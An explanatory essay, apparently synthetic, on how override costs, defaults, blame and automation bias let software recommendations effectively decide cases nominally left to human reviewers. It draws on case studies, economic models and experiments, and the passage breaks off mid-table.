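# How interface design and workflow dependence shift decision authority to software

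## What it means for decision authority to move to software

Software now proposes the outcome of many decisions that the law or an organisation's rules assign to a person. A program scores a defendant, ranks a job applicant, suggests a rent or drafts a change to a computer system, and a human reviewer accepts the proposal or changes it. The reviewer keeps the right to decide, but whether they also control the outcome depends partly on the design of the screen and of the work around it. If agreeing takes one click, but disagreeing takes a written reason, extra time and a supervisor's attention, reviewers will accept some proposals they would otherwise have changed. The problem is older than today's AI assistants, and much of the evidence comes from simple scoring systems in public offices.

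Between 2014 and 2019, clerks in Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three groups. A clerk interviewed each person and picked the answers from fixed lists. The software turned 24 pieces of data into a score and assigned the person to a group, which determined what help they could apply for. About 30 per cent of the unemployed were put in a group for which job centres had little to offer. The clerk could accept or refuse the result, but only a refusal required a justification. Early figures in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an account of the system's abolition, show that clerks overrode just under 1 result in 100. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) puts corrections below 4 per cent. AlgorithmWatch reports that clerks mostly had no time to consider cases in detail and feared repercussions from supervisors if someone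 later questioned a decision.

The override rate is the share of outputs that reviewers change or reject. It doesn't include cases where people steer the result beforehand, as some Polish clerks did through the answers they entered.

### Formal and real authority

Economists had terms for the clerk's position well before the job centres got their software. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) defines formal authority as "the right to decide" and real authority as "the effective control over decisions". Its examples are human hierarchies, in which shareholders have limited control over their board, top executives may dominate the board, and the executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions send up.

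In their explanation, who effectively decides depends on who is informed. A boss and a subordinate have to choose among projects that look alike until somebody investigates. Each puts in some effort and, with some probability, learns what the projects are worth. A boss who has learned this picks her own favourite. A boss who hasn't does best to approve what an informed subordinate proposes, because a blind choice could turn out much worse and his interests overlap with hers at least a little. If the boss learns with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, the subordinate effectively decides in a share (1 − *E*) × *e* of cases. For example, if the boss learns what the projects are worth in one case in ten and the subordinate does in nine out of ten, he effectively makes 81 per cent of the decisions, even though she keeps her full right to decide.

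Rubber-stamping is the boss's best choice given what she knows, even if she is neither lazy nor biased. Overload and urgency push real authority down the hierarchy because they leave her less time to inform herself. Aghion and Tirole mention the outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only after it is finished.

Most of this still applies if software takes the subordinate's place, but there are differences. In the model, a subordinate who has learned nothing admits it and recommends doing nothing, whereas the Polish software assigned a group to everyone with a completed questionnaire. The boss's loss of control also has a benefit in the model, because a subordinate with more real authority works harder at finding good projects. This incentive doesn't apply to software, so the case for letting it decide has to rest on accuracy or saved time.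 The most important difference here is that the boss's only difficulty in the model is finding out whether to overrule the subordinate, while real reviewers often face further difficulty in overruling the software even after they know better.

### What an override costs

Override cost is everything the reviewer pays to replace or reject the software's output. It has four parts.

| Part | What the reviewer pays | Example |
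|---|---|---|
| Effort | Clicks, typing, time | A caseworker must choose a reason from a menu to reject a recommendation, and needs none to accept it |
| Information | Whatever the reviewer has to look up in order to disagree | A clerk must reread a whole file to find out that a score rests on an outdated address |
| Scrutiny | The attention of whoever learns of the override | A supervisor receives a weekly list of the staff who departed from the software |
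| Liability | Blame if the override goes wrong | A doctor skips a test that the software advised, and the patient turns out to be ill |

Accepting also burdens the reviewer, though usually less than overriding does. This difference, the cost asymmetry, is what affects who decides. A form that takes twenty minutes whether the reviewer accepts or overrides is a nuisance, but it doesn't favour the software.

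Rejecting a software recommendation can take more effort than accepting it, as with a tool used by the Home Office, the British interior ministry. Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, or IPIC, recommends people for steps in immigration enforcement, including preparation for removal from the country. The campaign group Privacy International (2025) described the tool's training manuals in a complaint to the UK's data protection regulator. A caseworker who rejects a recommendation for removal work must select a reason from a drop-down menu, then update other Home Office databases so that the tool doesn't recommend the same person again. Caseworkers must also give a reason for the third option, putting a case on hold, but not for accepting. They have 5 days to change an acceptance and 20 to change a rejection. It isn't obvious how these deadlines affect the initial choice, but they leave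 less time to catch a mistaken acceptance than a mistaken rejection.

How much this matters is debatable. Rejecting a recommendation takes only one menu choice, and the box for a longer explanation is optional. The Home Office has also pointed out that accepting has no effect until staff enter the action in the main casework systems, which takes typing too. A November 2024 decision notice from the regulator, the ICO, records the ministry's position that staff may accept or reject recommendations and that there are no targets for either. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* had earlier cited case backlogs and "punishing targets" as reasons staff might rubber-stamp recommendations. Both could be true, because pressure to get through cases would favour the quicker button even without a quota for acceptances. The manuals show that the steps for accepting and rejecting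 are unequal, but finding out whether this changes decisions would require the acceptance rates and some idea of how many recommendations were wrong. After the complaint, Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported that the regulator was looking into it.

Overriding a recommendation always takes effort, but it exposes the reviewer to liability only if the override turns out badly. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) gives the example of a doctor facing a malpractice claim, who has to show that the treatment did not deviate from accepted practice. This is easier if the doctor followed the recommendation. In formal models, a penalty on every override can lead reviewers to follow a recommendation they know is wrong, while a penalty only on failed overrides cannot.

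Decision-makers also tend to be blamed more for taking a chance than for being too cautious. A judge who releases a defendant despite a high-risk score can be blamed if the defendant commits a crime, but one who jails a defendant despite a low-risk score is fairly safe, because nobody will see what the defendant would have done if released. McLaughlin and Spiess note the same asymmetry for doctors who order needless tests and managers who turn away good applicants. So even with the same interface, overriding a tool can be much riskier for the user than following it when the tool recommends caution, but hardly riskier when it recommends taking a chance.

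### Defaults, friction and the habit of trusting

The default is the outcome that takes effect if the reviewer does nothing or only confirms. In the Polish job centres, it was the group the software computed. A recommendation can work as a default even on a screen with two equal buttons, if the people who later judge the decision treat following the recommendation as normal and expect the reviewer to explain any departure.

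Friction is a step that slows an action down, whether or not someone added it on purpose. It often serves a useful purpose. According to the Home Office manuals, the reasons given for rejections help to identify faults in the tool's rules and data, which developers need to know about to fix them. But only people who disagree with the tool have to do the extra work of giving reasons. A designer could collect much the same information by asking for a reason on a random sample of all decisions, including acceptances.

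Auto-accept is a setting that puts the software's outputs into effect without review, usually within limits. A programmer might let a coding assistant edit files in one folder without asking and require approval for anything outside it. The programmer then no longer reviews a whole class of decisions in advance, and overriding one means noticing the result afterwards and undoing it.

Automation bias means following an automated output without adequate checking, or missing a problem because the software did not flag it. Unlike the other three, it describes the reviewer's behaviour, and it can occur even when overriding the software is easy and carries no penalty. In the opinion article *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) draws on his own experiments and reports that people came to rely more on assistance that gave them direct answers than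 on assistance that supported their own deliberation. When the system later gave wrong guidance, this reliance made them worse at spotting even obvious errors.

All of these concern individual decisions. An organisation's switching cost, what it would have to pay to stop using the software altogether, builds up separately over months and years.

### Why reviewers accept

Suppose a log shows that the reviewers in an office accepted 97 of the software's 100 outputs. Three different situations could produce that log. The software may have been right 97 times, and competent reviewers caught the three errors. The software may have often been wrong, but the reviewers believed it because a precise-looking score changed their minds. Or the reviewers may have thought fifteen outputs were wrong but objected to only three, because each objection meant a form, a late evening or an awkward conversation.

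Only the reviewers who accept twelve recommendations they would otherwise override are responding to the extra burden of overriding. If overriding were no more burdensome than accepting, reviewers would still accept 97 recommendations from software that is accurate or that they believe, but the deterred reviewers would override fifteen instead of three. In economic terms, McLaughlin and Spiess distinguish between recommendations that change what decision-makers believe and those that change what they prefer to do given their beliefs. The distinction matters in practice because the two effects need very different remedies. For example, making the override button easier to reach won't affect reviewers who don't want to override.

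A reviewer who never looks at the evidence falls awkwardly in between. If checking takes ten minutes and accepting takes a second, he may never form an opinion to suppress, and if asked, he will sincerely say that he agrees. If easier checking would have led him to disagree, the obstacle is the effort of getting information. If he would ignore contrary evidence even on the same screen, he has been persuaded. The two conditions probably reinforce each other. Spatola argues that the ability to detect errors erodes especially where the burden of questioning the system exceeds the apparent benefit.

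The Polish case shows how imperfect evidence can help sort through the explanations. Accuracy seems an unlikely one, since the country's Supreme Audit Office found the profiling ineffective and capable of discriminating, for instance against single mothers and people with disabilities. Staff don't seem to have been convinced of its value either. In a government evaluation cited by AlgorithmWatch, 44 per cent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted it changed. That leaves the shortage of time and the fear of supervisors, both of which discourage clerks from correcting results. This isn't proof, because the percentages describe offices rather than individual clerks, and a clerk who thinks the whole exercise pointless may see little reason to correct any one result.

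Making it harder to override software than to accept its output is not always a fault. Suppose the software gets 10 cases in 100 wrong, and reviewers who can override it freely do so in 20. If they correct 8 errors and spoil 12 good outputs, 14 mistakes remain, whereas a rule that made overriding nearly impossible would leave about 10. If they correct the same 8 errors but spoil only 3 good outputs, free overriding leaves 5 mistakes and the strict rule doubles them. Such a rule therefore helps only if the overrides it prevents would do more harm than good. Reviewers who would do worse than the software on their own may still be worth listening to in the few cases where they object. Requiring a moderate effort to override can help if reviewers make that effort only when they are sure, and tend to be right when they are sure. It doesn't help if they make the effort only when they have time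 to spare.

McLaughlin and Spiess similarly concede that when reviewers weigh possible mistakes differently from the system's designer, extra adherence may improve decisions by the designer's standard, though it loses some of what only the reviewer knew. A rule of this kind still moves real authority to the software, but for a reason that someone can state and test. The test needs repeating whenever the software or the mix of cases changes.

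Each kind of evidence on these questions has limits. Formal models can show how large the burden of disagreeing with software must be to change a reasonable reviewer's choice, but not how large it is in any actual office. Experiments can vary only that burden while keeping the software and cases fixed. This is the best way to distinguish reviewers who defer because disagreeing is burdensome from those the software has persuaded, though the participants are often volunteers with no career at stake. Field studies observe judges, doctors and caseworkers making decisions with real consequences, but new tools tend to arrive with new training and supervision, making their effects hard to separate. Court filings, such as those about the rent-setting software of the American company RealPage, can reveal internal documents that researchers would never have obtained, but these are selected by parties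 who want to win. Usage logs record what reviewers did and very little about why. Auditors can insert wrong outputs to test whether reviewers catch them, but to learn what stopped reviewers from objecting, they must also vary the burden of doing so.

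## How the cost of disagreeing changes a decision

Suppose a reviewer thinks a recommendation is wrong with probability *q*. Overriding a wrong output gains the reviewer *B*, and overriding a right one loses the same amount. An override also costs *k* more than accepting, however it turns out. Compared with accepting, overriding is then worth *qB* − (1 − *q*)*B* − *k* on average, which is above zero only if

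*q* > 1/2 + *k*/(2*B*).

This model is only an illustration, and its numbers are made up. Say *B* is worth 20 minutes of the reviewer's time. If overriding takes no more effort than accepting, the reviewer should override whenever the output is more likely wrong than right. If overriding takes 4 extra minutes, the probability of error above which the reviewer should override rises from 0.5 to 0.6. With 10 extra minutes, it rises to 0.75. At 20 extra minutes, overriding is never worthwhile, even for a reviewer who is certain the output is wrong.

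A high threshold for overriding can be reasonable. If replacing an output takes ten minutes of necessary work, a reviewer who lets a slightly doubtful one through may be using the time well. Ten minutes spent on a form that nobody reads deters the reviewer just as much but achieves nothing. The threshold also depends on who bears the harm of a wrong decision. If the reviewer bears only 5 of the 20 minutes of harm, 4 extra minutes of effort raise the threshold to 0.9, and 5 stop overrides altogether.

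### When checking stops paying

The threshold only matters to reviewers who have formed an opinion, and forming one takes time. Suppose 3 per cent of outputs are wrong and a check finds every error. A reviewer who doesn't check will accept everything, because 3 per cent is far below any of the thresholds above. Checking changes the decision in 3 cases out of 100, and each time it saves the reviewer 20 minutes minus *k*, the extra time overriding takes. So a check is worthwhile only if it takes less than 0.03 × (20 − *k*) minutes, which is 36 seconds if overriding takes no extra time and about 29 seconds if it takes 4 extra minutes.

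Now suppose that a check takes 30 seconds. If overriding takes no extra time, the reviewer checks everything and no error gets through. If each override takes 4 extra minutes, checking is no longer worth the time, so the reviewer stops checking and all three errors per hundred get through. The reviewer would gladly have spent the 4 minutes on any error they found, but they find none because they don't check.

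Better software has the same effect. If its error rate falls from 3 to 2 per cent, a check saves only 24 seconds on average, even when overriding the software takes no time. The reviewer stops checking, and the share of wrong final decisions rises from zero to 2 per cent. On these numbers that is reasonable, since skipping 100 checks saves 50 minutes and the two errors waste 40. It is a bad choice if the errors harm somebody else far more than they harm the reviewer.

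The sudden jump from full checking to none comes partly from treating a check as all or nothing. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) instead models checking as a search, in which longer checks find more errors but each extra minute finds fewer. In Lijo's example, an existing error takes 5 minutes on average to find and 10 to repair, while an error that escapes does 600 minutes of damage. Checking is worthwhile only if the software errs in more than 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85 per cent, of cases. Above that rate, a well-informed reviewer checks for about 12 minutes if 10 per cent of outputs are wrong and about 6 minutes if 3 per cent are. In both cases, the same 0.85 per cent of outputs go out with an error. More accurate software therefore saves time but does not reduce the share of errors that get through, until it is accurate enough that checking stops.

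In this formula, time spent overriding the software acts like repair time. Adding 4 minutes hardly matters when a mistake would cause 600 minutes of damage. But if the reviewer would personally bear only 30 of those minutes, checking is worth their time only above an error rate of 25 per cent, and the extra 4 minutes raise that threshold to 31 per cent. Small obstacles to overriding should therefore do most harm where mistakes fall on claimants, patients or defendants rather than on reviewers.

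Paying reviewers to be careful gets more expensive as the software improves. If reviewers earn a bonus for every correct final output and the software's error rate is 3 per cent, a perfect check raises the chance of earning the bonus by only 3 percentage points, so the bonus has to be worth about 33 times the effort of the check. The employer also pays it on the 97 in every 100 outputs that were already right. At an error rate of 0.3 per cent, the multiple is about 333. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of sustaining any effort grows without limit as the software approaches perfection. It builds on work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, whose argument Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises for managers. The result doesn't cover pay that rewards something else, such as catching errors that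 the employer planted.

### A model of blame

McLaughlin and Spiess build their main model around blame for overrides that go wrong. In their running example, a judge either jails a defendant, which they call the safe action, or releases him, the risky one. She loses *c*<sub>I</sub> if she jails someone who would have caused no trouble, and *c*<sub>II</sub> if she releases someone who then commits a crime or fails to appear. If she puts the probability of a bad outcome at *p*, her expected loss is (1 − *p*)*c*<sub>I</sub> from jailing and *p* × *c*<sub>II</sub> from releasing. The two are equal at *p* = *c*<sub>I</sub>/(*c*<sub>I</sub> + *c*<sub>II</sub>), so she releases anyone at or below that level of risk.

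A recommendation adds two penalties. The judge incurs Δ<sub>II</sub> if she releases someone against a "safe" recommendation and it ends badly. She incurs Δ<sub>I</sub> if she jails someone against a "risky" recommendation and he would have been fine. These penalties fall only on the judge. Society loses the same *c*<sub>I</sub> or *c*<sub>II</sub> whatever the software recommended.

For example, suppose a bad release is four times as serious as a needless detention (*c*<sub>I</sub> = 1, *c*<sub>II</sub> = 4), and the penalties are Δ<sub>II</sub> = 5 and Δ<sub>I</sub> = 1.

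| Situation | The judge releases if *p* is at most | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| No penalties | *c*<sub>I</sub>/(*c*<sub>I</sub> + *c*<sub>II</sub>) | 0.20 |
| After a "safe" (jail) recommendation | *c*<sub>I</sub>/(*c*<sub>I</sub> + *c*<sub>II</sub> + Δ<sub>II</sub>) | 0.10 |
| After a "risky" (release) recommendation | (*c*<sub>I</sub> + Δ<sub>I</sub>)/(*c*<sub>I</sub> + *c*<sub>II</sub> + Δ<sub>I</sub>) | 0.33 |

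In every row, *p* is the judge's estimate after she has seen the recommendation. It already reflects whatever she could learn from the software, so the shift from 0.20 to 0.10 or 0.33 comes from the penalties alone.

After considering everything, including a recommendation to jail the defendant, the judge puts his risk at 15 per cent. The expected cost to society is 0.60 if she releases him and 0.85 if she jails him, so he should go free. But the penalty for disagreeing with the recommendation raises her own expected cost of releasing him to 1.35, so she jails him. If she instead puts the risk at 25 per cent and the recommendation is to release, the penalty leads her to release a defendant she would jail by her own standard.

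In real decisions, reviewers may follow a recommendation because it persuades them or because they would be penalized for disagreeing. To separate these effects, researchers need either cases where the recommendation changes but the information does not, which Alex Albright looked for in Kentucky bail decisions, or measures from signal detection theory, which distinguish how well reviewers spot errors from how readily they object.

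McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a flat cost on every deviation. If both kinds of error are equally serious, the threshold is the same as in the effort model above. With the unequal costs in the judge's example, a flat cost of 0.5 for overriding a "jail" recommendation lowers her threshold to 0.10, as the penalty of 5 did. A defendant at that threshold has a one-in-ten chance of a bad outcome, so the penalty of 5 averages 0.5. A small nuisance that comes with every override can therefore deter as much as a severe but unlikely punishment. Once the flat cost exceeds 1, she jails even defendants she knows to be harmless.

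McLaughlin and Spiess show that loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, can produce the same behaviour without penalties from a supervisor or a court. They assume that the judge compares each outcome with what she would have got by following the recommendation. If she weighs losses twice as heavily as gains, the thresholds in the example are 0.11 and 0.33, close to those in the table. An office that stopped reprimanding people for failed overrides might therefore still see some of the effect.

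### Changing or withholding the recommendation

McLaughlin and Spiess treat the penalties as fixed and look for designs that reduce their effect. One is to give the more distorting recommendation less often. If judges are afraid to release people against a "jail" recommendation, the software should recommend release in some borderline cases where it would otherwise recommend jail. The designer then has to know roughly how afraid the judges are and accept that the recommendation is no longer the software's best guess. Part of the benefit also disappears, because judges who understand the new rule read each remaining "jail" recommendation as a sign of higher risk. They become slightly stricter after either recommendation.

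Another remedy is to withhold the recommendation in uncertain cases, so that the judge has nothing to override. The effect on the judge's information depends on what the software showed before. If judges saw only "jail" or "release", adding "no recommendation" tells them more, because it marks the case as borderline. If they saw a full risk score, withholding it between, say, 45 and 55 per cent means that they can no longer tell a 46 from a 54. A judge with no fear of blame loses that information and gains nothing in return. The paper proves that some version of the three-category design always does at least as well as either the judge or the software alone, provided that "no recommendation" carries no penalty of its own.

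The paper's simplest example makes it possible to put numbers on the gains. The judge and the software each see a separate clue, a number spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the outcome is bad if the two numbers add up to at least 1. Applying the paper's formulas to the costs above, with only the penalty for failed releases, gives these expected losses per 1,000 defendants, counted in needless detentions:

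| Design | Judge without fear of blame | Judge facing Δ<sub>II</sub> = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendations at all | 400 | 400 |
| "Jail" or "release", divided at 0.5 | 200 | 206 |
| "Jail" or "release", dividing line adjusted to the judge | 200 | 206 |
| "Jail", "release" or no recommendation | 133 | 136 |

Blame does little damage in this example. It leads to about 21 more needless detentions but prevents about 4 bad releases, each of which counts four times as much as a needless detention. Adjusting the dividing line from 0.5 to about 0.515 recovers almost nothing. Adding the third category saves 70 for a judge who fears blame, but it would have saved 67 for one who doesn't, so nearly all of the gain comes from the finer information. The example is favorable because the software's clue is as good as the judge's and entirely new to her. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in other settings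 the distortion can be bad enough to make giving any recommendation worse than giving none.

There is some experimental evidence on withholding, but not on blame. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, had 1,083 people each make 25 hypothetical hiring decisions. Participants knew which role the applicant wanted, and the software had only the applicant's personality type. Either piece of information, used perfectly, was enough to get 76 per cent of decisions right.

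People without recommendations got 69.5 per cent right, and those who saw the software's own best guess got 76.2 per cent. Withholding that guess for two of the five personality types raised the figure to 78.8 per cent. The best result, 81.6 per cent, came from software that always gave a recommendation. Its designers had tailored the recommendations to the two roles where people were unsure and ignored engineering applicants, whom participants already knew to be good. Adding withholding to this version gave 80.1 per cent, a statistically indistinguishable result.

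Directing advice at the cases where people needed it seems to have mattered more than withholding it. Participants could earn a bonus for a correct decision and faced no added penalty for deviating from the advice, so the experiment can't show whether withholding advice relieves a fear of blame. McLaughlin and Spiess also cite Noti and Chen (2023), who found that people who received advice only some of the time relied on it more when they got it. If that holds in real offices, withholding advice returns authority to reviewers in borderline cases but shifts more of it to the software in all others.

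### Who should have the final say

In the blame model, the judge gets private information without effort. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, assume instead that a human has to work to find out which option is better, and will do so only with sufficient reason. An organisation chooses whether the human or the AI gets the final say. The AI's choices fit the organisation's goals better, but the organisation may need the human's effort.

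Athey and colleagues find that when an organization wants the human to make that effort, it becomes more likely to give the human authority. It also invests less in making the AI reliable, and may even adopt one that is biased. A weaker AI leaves the human more to find out, whereas the reviewer with the 30-second check stopped looking because the software had improved.

They allow the right to decide to be reassigned, whereas McLaughlin and Spiess leave it with the human and adjust the software's advice. Neither approach gives much support to an arrangement in which the human keeps the formal right to decide but finds it very hard to use. The organisation still pays for a reviewer, who has little reason to investigate. If human effort adds too little to justify its cost, letting the software decide openly and moving the staff to appeals would probably serve people better, where the law allows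 it. If the effort is valuable, overriding the software has to be easy enough for reviewers to act on what they find.

*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026), which builds on Aghion and Tirole among others, proposes continually adjusting an AI's authority as evidence about the AI comes in. But much of that evidence has to come from people who check the AI's work, and they will check less as its authority grows.

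### Where the assumptions fail

All of these calculations require reviewers to know roughly how often the software is wrong, but few have a long enough record of checked outputs to know this. In the example with the 600-minute errors, Lijo calculates that someone would have to check 352 outputs and find no errors to be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 0.85 per cent.

In Lijo's model, underestimating the software's error rate can do more harm than overestimating it. If the software errs often and a reviewer believes errors are ten times rarer than they are, the reviewer saves about 12 minutes of checking per task, but the total loss, including damage from missed errors, rises by 33.5 minutes. Overestimating by the same factor adds only about 7 minutes. Lijo tested the prediction on an AI model checking briefs drafted by another AI. When the instructions understated the drafter's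 error rate tenfold, the checker looked up 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief and missed a wrong figure in 22.5 per cent of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. This result supports the model's logic but isn't evidence about people.

A reviewer who knew the average error rate still wouldn't know which individual cases were wrong. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) points out that the features that make a task hard for people don't necessarily make it hard for an AI, which may pass a business-school exam and then fail a spelling test. A reviewer who expects errors in the cases that look difficult may use the available time to check the wrong ones.

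Experience doesn't necessarily correct these beliefs. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan study a decision-maker who supervises a machine through a long series of high-stakes choices, such as whether to perform a biopsy. According to ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans*, they found that the context of the work can prevent the decision-maker from learning whether the machine is better. For example, if a doctor decides against a biopsy, no laboratory result shows whether she or the machine was right.

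Treating each decision separately causes different problems, because an override can lead someone to fix a fault that would have spoiled later cases too. In the effort model, if an override takes 10 minutes and reporting a real fault also prevents five more errors that would each waste 20 minutes, overriding is worthwhile for the organisation once the output has a 21 per cent chance of being wrong. A reviewer who considers only the current case still waits until the chance exceeds 75 per cent.

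Reviewers may also change as recommendations become routine. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) assumes in its model, without measuring it, that judges respond more strongly to recommendations when a larger share of their cases carry one. If that is right, withholding many recommendations would weaken judges' response to the rest, which is the opposite of what Noti and Chen found. A designer considering withholding as a remedy needs to know which effect is stronger among their reviewers.

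The models also assume that reviewers stay equally good at spotting errors. In *The Institutional Window* (2026), skill instead grows when people work through cases where the AI fails, and fades when they leave cases to it. To keep their skill, people must then handle a share γ/(φπ + γ) of cases themselves, where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how much people learn from each failure and γ is how fast unused skill fades. If φ and γ are equal, that share is 91 per cent when the AI fails in 10 per cent of cases, and 97 per cent when it fails in 3 per cent.

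For radiology, the paper likewise puts the share above 90%. The required share still rises with reliability if checking correct outputs teaches something, as long as it teaches less than working through a failure. The exact shares depend on learning rates that are hard to measure, but the upward trend makes the earlier results worse. A reviewer whose skill has faded takes longer over each check and is less sure of the findings, so fewer doubts are strong enough to prompt an override, even if overriding is no harder than before.

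## Experiments that vary the effort of accepting and overriding

Few experiments have kept the software's suggestions fixed and varied only the effort of accepting or overriding them. Far more have changed the default, usually for choices that don't involve software.

### How strong defaults are

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, pooled 58 comparisons covering 73,675 people. In each, some people had to opt in to something, such as a savings plan or organ donation, and others had to opt out of it. People were more likely to end up with an option if it was the default, by an average of 0.68 standard deviations, or about 27 percentage points in the studies with a yes-or-no choice.

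The results varied widely, but 46 of the 58 comparisons showed a clear effect in the expected direction. Ten showed no clear effect and two went the other way. *The impact of experience on the tendency to accept recommended defaults* (Roth, Waldman and Erev, 2024) describes the two reversals. In one study, fewer patients turned up for a repeat colonoscopy if the clinic had booked them in by default. In the other, which posed a hypothetical question, fewer parents agreed to have their sons vaccinated against HPV at school when vaccination was the default. The original researchers suggested that patients did not see the booked date as a real commitment, and that parents refused as a way of objecting to compulsory vaccination.

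The figure of 27 points also overstates how far a default moves people from what they would otherwise choose, because it compares two opposite defaults. White (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, describes an organ-donation experiment with a neutral version in which people had to choose without a default. The share who agreed to donate was 82 per cent when donating was the default, 42 per cent when not donating was the default, and 79 per cent in the neutral version. The two defaults were therefore 40 points apart, but the default in favour of donation raised agreement only 3 points above the neutral version. Measuring how a pre-filled answer influences a reviewer likewise requires a comparison with a blank field. White adds that recent research has found default effects to be smaller and less consistent than the famous early results.

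Defaults can work in at least three ways. People may take the default as advice from whoever designed the choice (endorsement), treat it as something they already have and would lose by switching (endowment), or want to avoid the work of changing it (ease). Only ease concerns the effort of overriding. Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders rate how much each of the three was likely to matter in each study. Defaults had larger effects in studies that rated higher on endorsement or endowment, but not in studies that rated higher on ease.

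This result is weak evidence against the idea that effort shifts decisions, because the studies hardly varied how much effort switching took. Jachimowicz and colleagues warn against reading much into it. None of the 58 comparisons included a difference like the one they describe in Chile, where opting out of organ donation used to mean ticking a box while renewing an identity card and later required a notarised statement. The comparisons do show that a default can have a large effect even when changing it takes almost no work. Giving a reviewer equally convenient buttons for accepting and overriding the software's answer therefore removes only one of that answer's advantages.

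### Making the reviewer supply the right answer

The most direct test of override effort is *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each screen showed a table from a report and a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI." (Scope 3 covers indirect emissions along a company's supply chain.) The worker marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the statements themselves, copying the kinds of error that real language models had made on the same material, so they knew which ones were wrong.

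Everybody saw the same ten tables. The researchers varied three features of the task independently of each other, which gave eight groups:

- Workers who marked a figure as incorrect either had to type in the right one or could simply move on.
- The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong.
- Half of the workers could win a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they were among the most accurate 10 per cent.

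The first three tables served to create an impression of the AI, so only the last seven counted towards the results. The AI's suggestions were wrong for four of those seven.

As the researchers had predicted, people marked fewer suggestions as incorrect when they had to type in the right figure. They missed more of the AI's errors, but they also changed fewer correct suggestions, and this second effect was at least as important. Workers who had to supply a correction handled 68 per cent of the suggestions correctly, compared with 66 per cent for workers who didn't. That difference was statistically significant in the simple comparison but disappeared in a regression that controlled for workers' characteristics. Beck and colleagues mention the missed errors in their abstract but not the fall in needless changes, which makes the extra step sound more harmful than it was. In the results section,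 they call the tendency to under-report errors weak.

If missed errors rose by 3 percentage points, for example, accuracy would fall by about 1.7 points, because four of the seven suggestions were wrong. For accuracy to still end up 2 points higher, needless changes to the three right suggestions would have to fall by almost 9 points. So the requirement probably prevented quite a lot of bad overrides. It may have put people off overriding, or it may have made them look at the table again to find the right figure and discover that the AI's was right. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

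Whether such a requirement is a good idea depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a missed error and a needless change are equally bad, the requirement did no harm here and perhaps a little good. It did harm if a missed error puts a wrong emissions figure in an investor's database, while a needless change only means that a colleague checks the table again. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group decide which suggestions are wrong and another group correct them, so that the first group has no reason to call a doubtful figure correct just to avoid the typing.

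The difficulty of the error mattered far more than the extra typing. Workers caught 82 per cent of misspelt or invented figures, such as those with two digits swapped, and about 77 per cent of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 per cent of errors that required applying the definitions from the tutorial. In one table, the AI's figure was correct, but workers had to know about two methods of accounting for purchased electricity to recognise this, and only 21 per cent accepted it. Making the override button more convenient would have done little in these cases.

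The bonus had no clear effect on any measure, possibly because it was small and uncertain. A worker with an average chance of winning could expect 7.5 pence. Beck and colleagues also think that many workers were already trying as hard as they could, and that better pay can't help people who don't understand the table. The result is therefore weak evidence about large or certain rewards, or about rewards specifically for catching planted errors.

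The accuracy of the first three suggestions had no clear effect either. Workers who had just seen three errors in a row were about as likely to accept the next suggestion as those who had seen none. They may have judged each table on its own, or arrived with a view of AI that three examples couldn't change.

Some evidence supports the second explanation. A week earlier, some of the workers had answered six questions about AI and automation in what looked like an unrelated survey. Those who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate, though they also changed more correct suggestions. This pattern remained after the researchers accounted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. However, fewer than half of the workers had taken the survey, and the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so some other trait of sceptical people may be responsible. Scepticism was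 also especially useful in this task because most of the suggestions were wrong. With software that errs in 3 cases out of 100, it would mostly lead workers to change correct outputs.

Beck and colleagues had no group that read the tables without suggestions, so they couldn't measure the effect of the AI's figure. An earlier study, *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (Levy and colleagues, 2021), tested pre-filled answers with 18 clinicians, who marked medical terms in clinical notes and matched each one to a standard label. The clinicians generally learned when to trust the software's label suggestions. But when the software had already filled in the annotations, they let some improper ones stand and were less likely to add terms it had missed. An experiment in which people judge one suggestion at a time wouldn't detect those missed terms, because there is no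 suggestion to accept or override.

### Asking for a reason either way

In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) added work to both accepting and overriding suggestions. Students in a data science course at an American university each spent 20 minutes writing a short proposal for a data analysis, and the language model GPT-4.1 then produced eight suggestions for improving it. Four were sound. The other four each had a deliberate flaw: one cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, one recommended irrelevant data, one drew an illogical conclusion from possible results, and one proposed a structure unsuited to a proposal.

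In the main comparison, 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion with a click, while another 64 also had to write a short reason for each acceptance or rejection.

| | Click only | Click and written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |
| Median time, students who accepted all eight | 53 seconds | 123 seconds |
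| Median time, everyone else | 121 seconds | 297 seconds |

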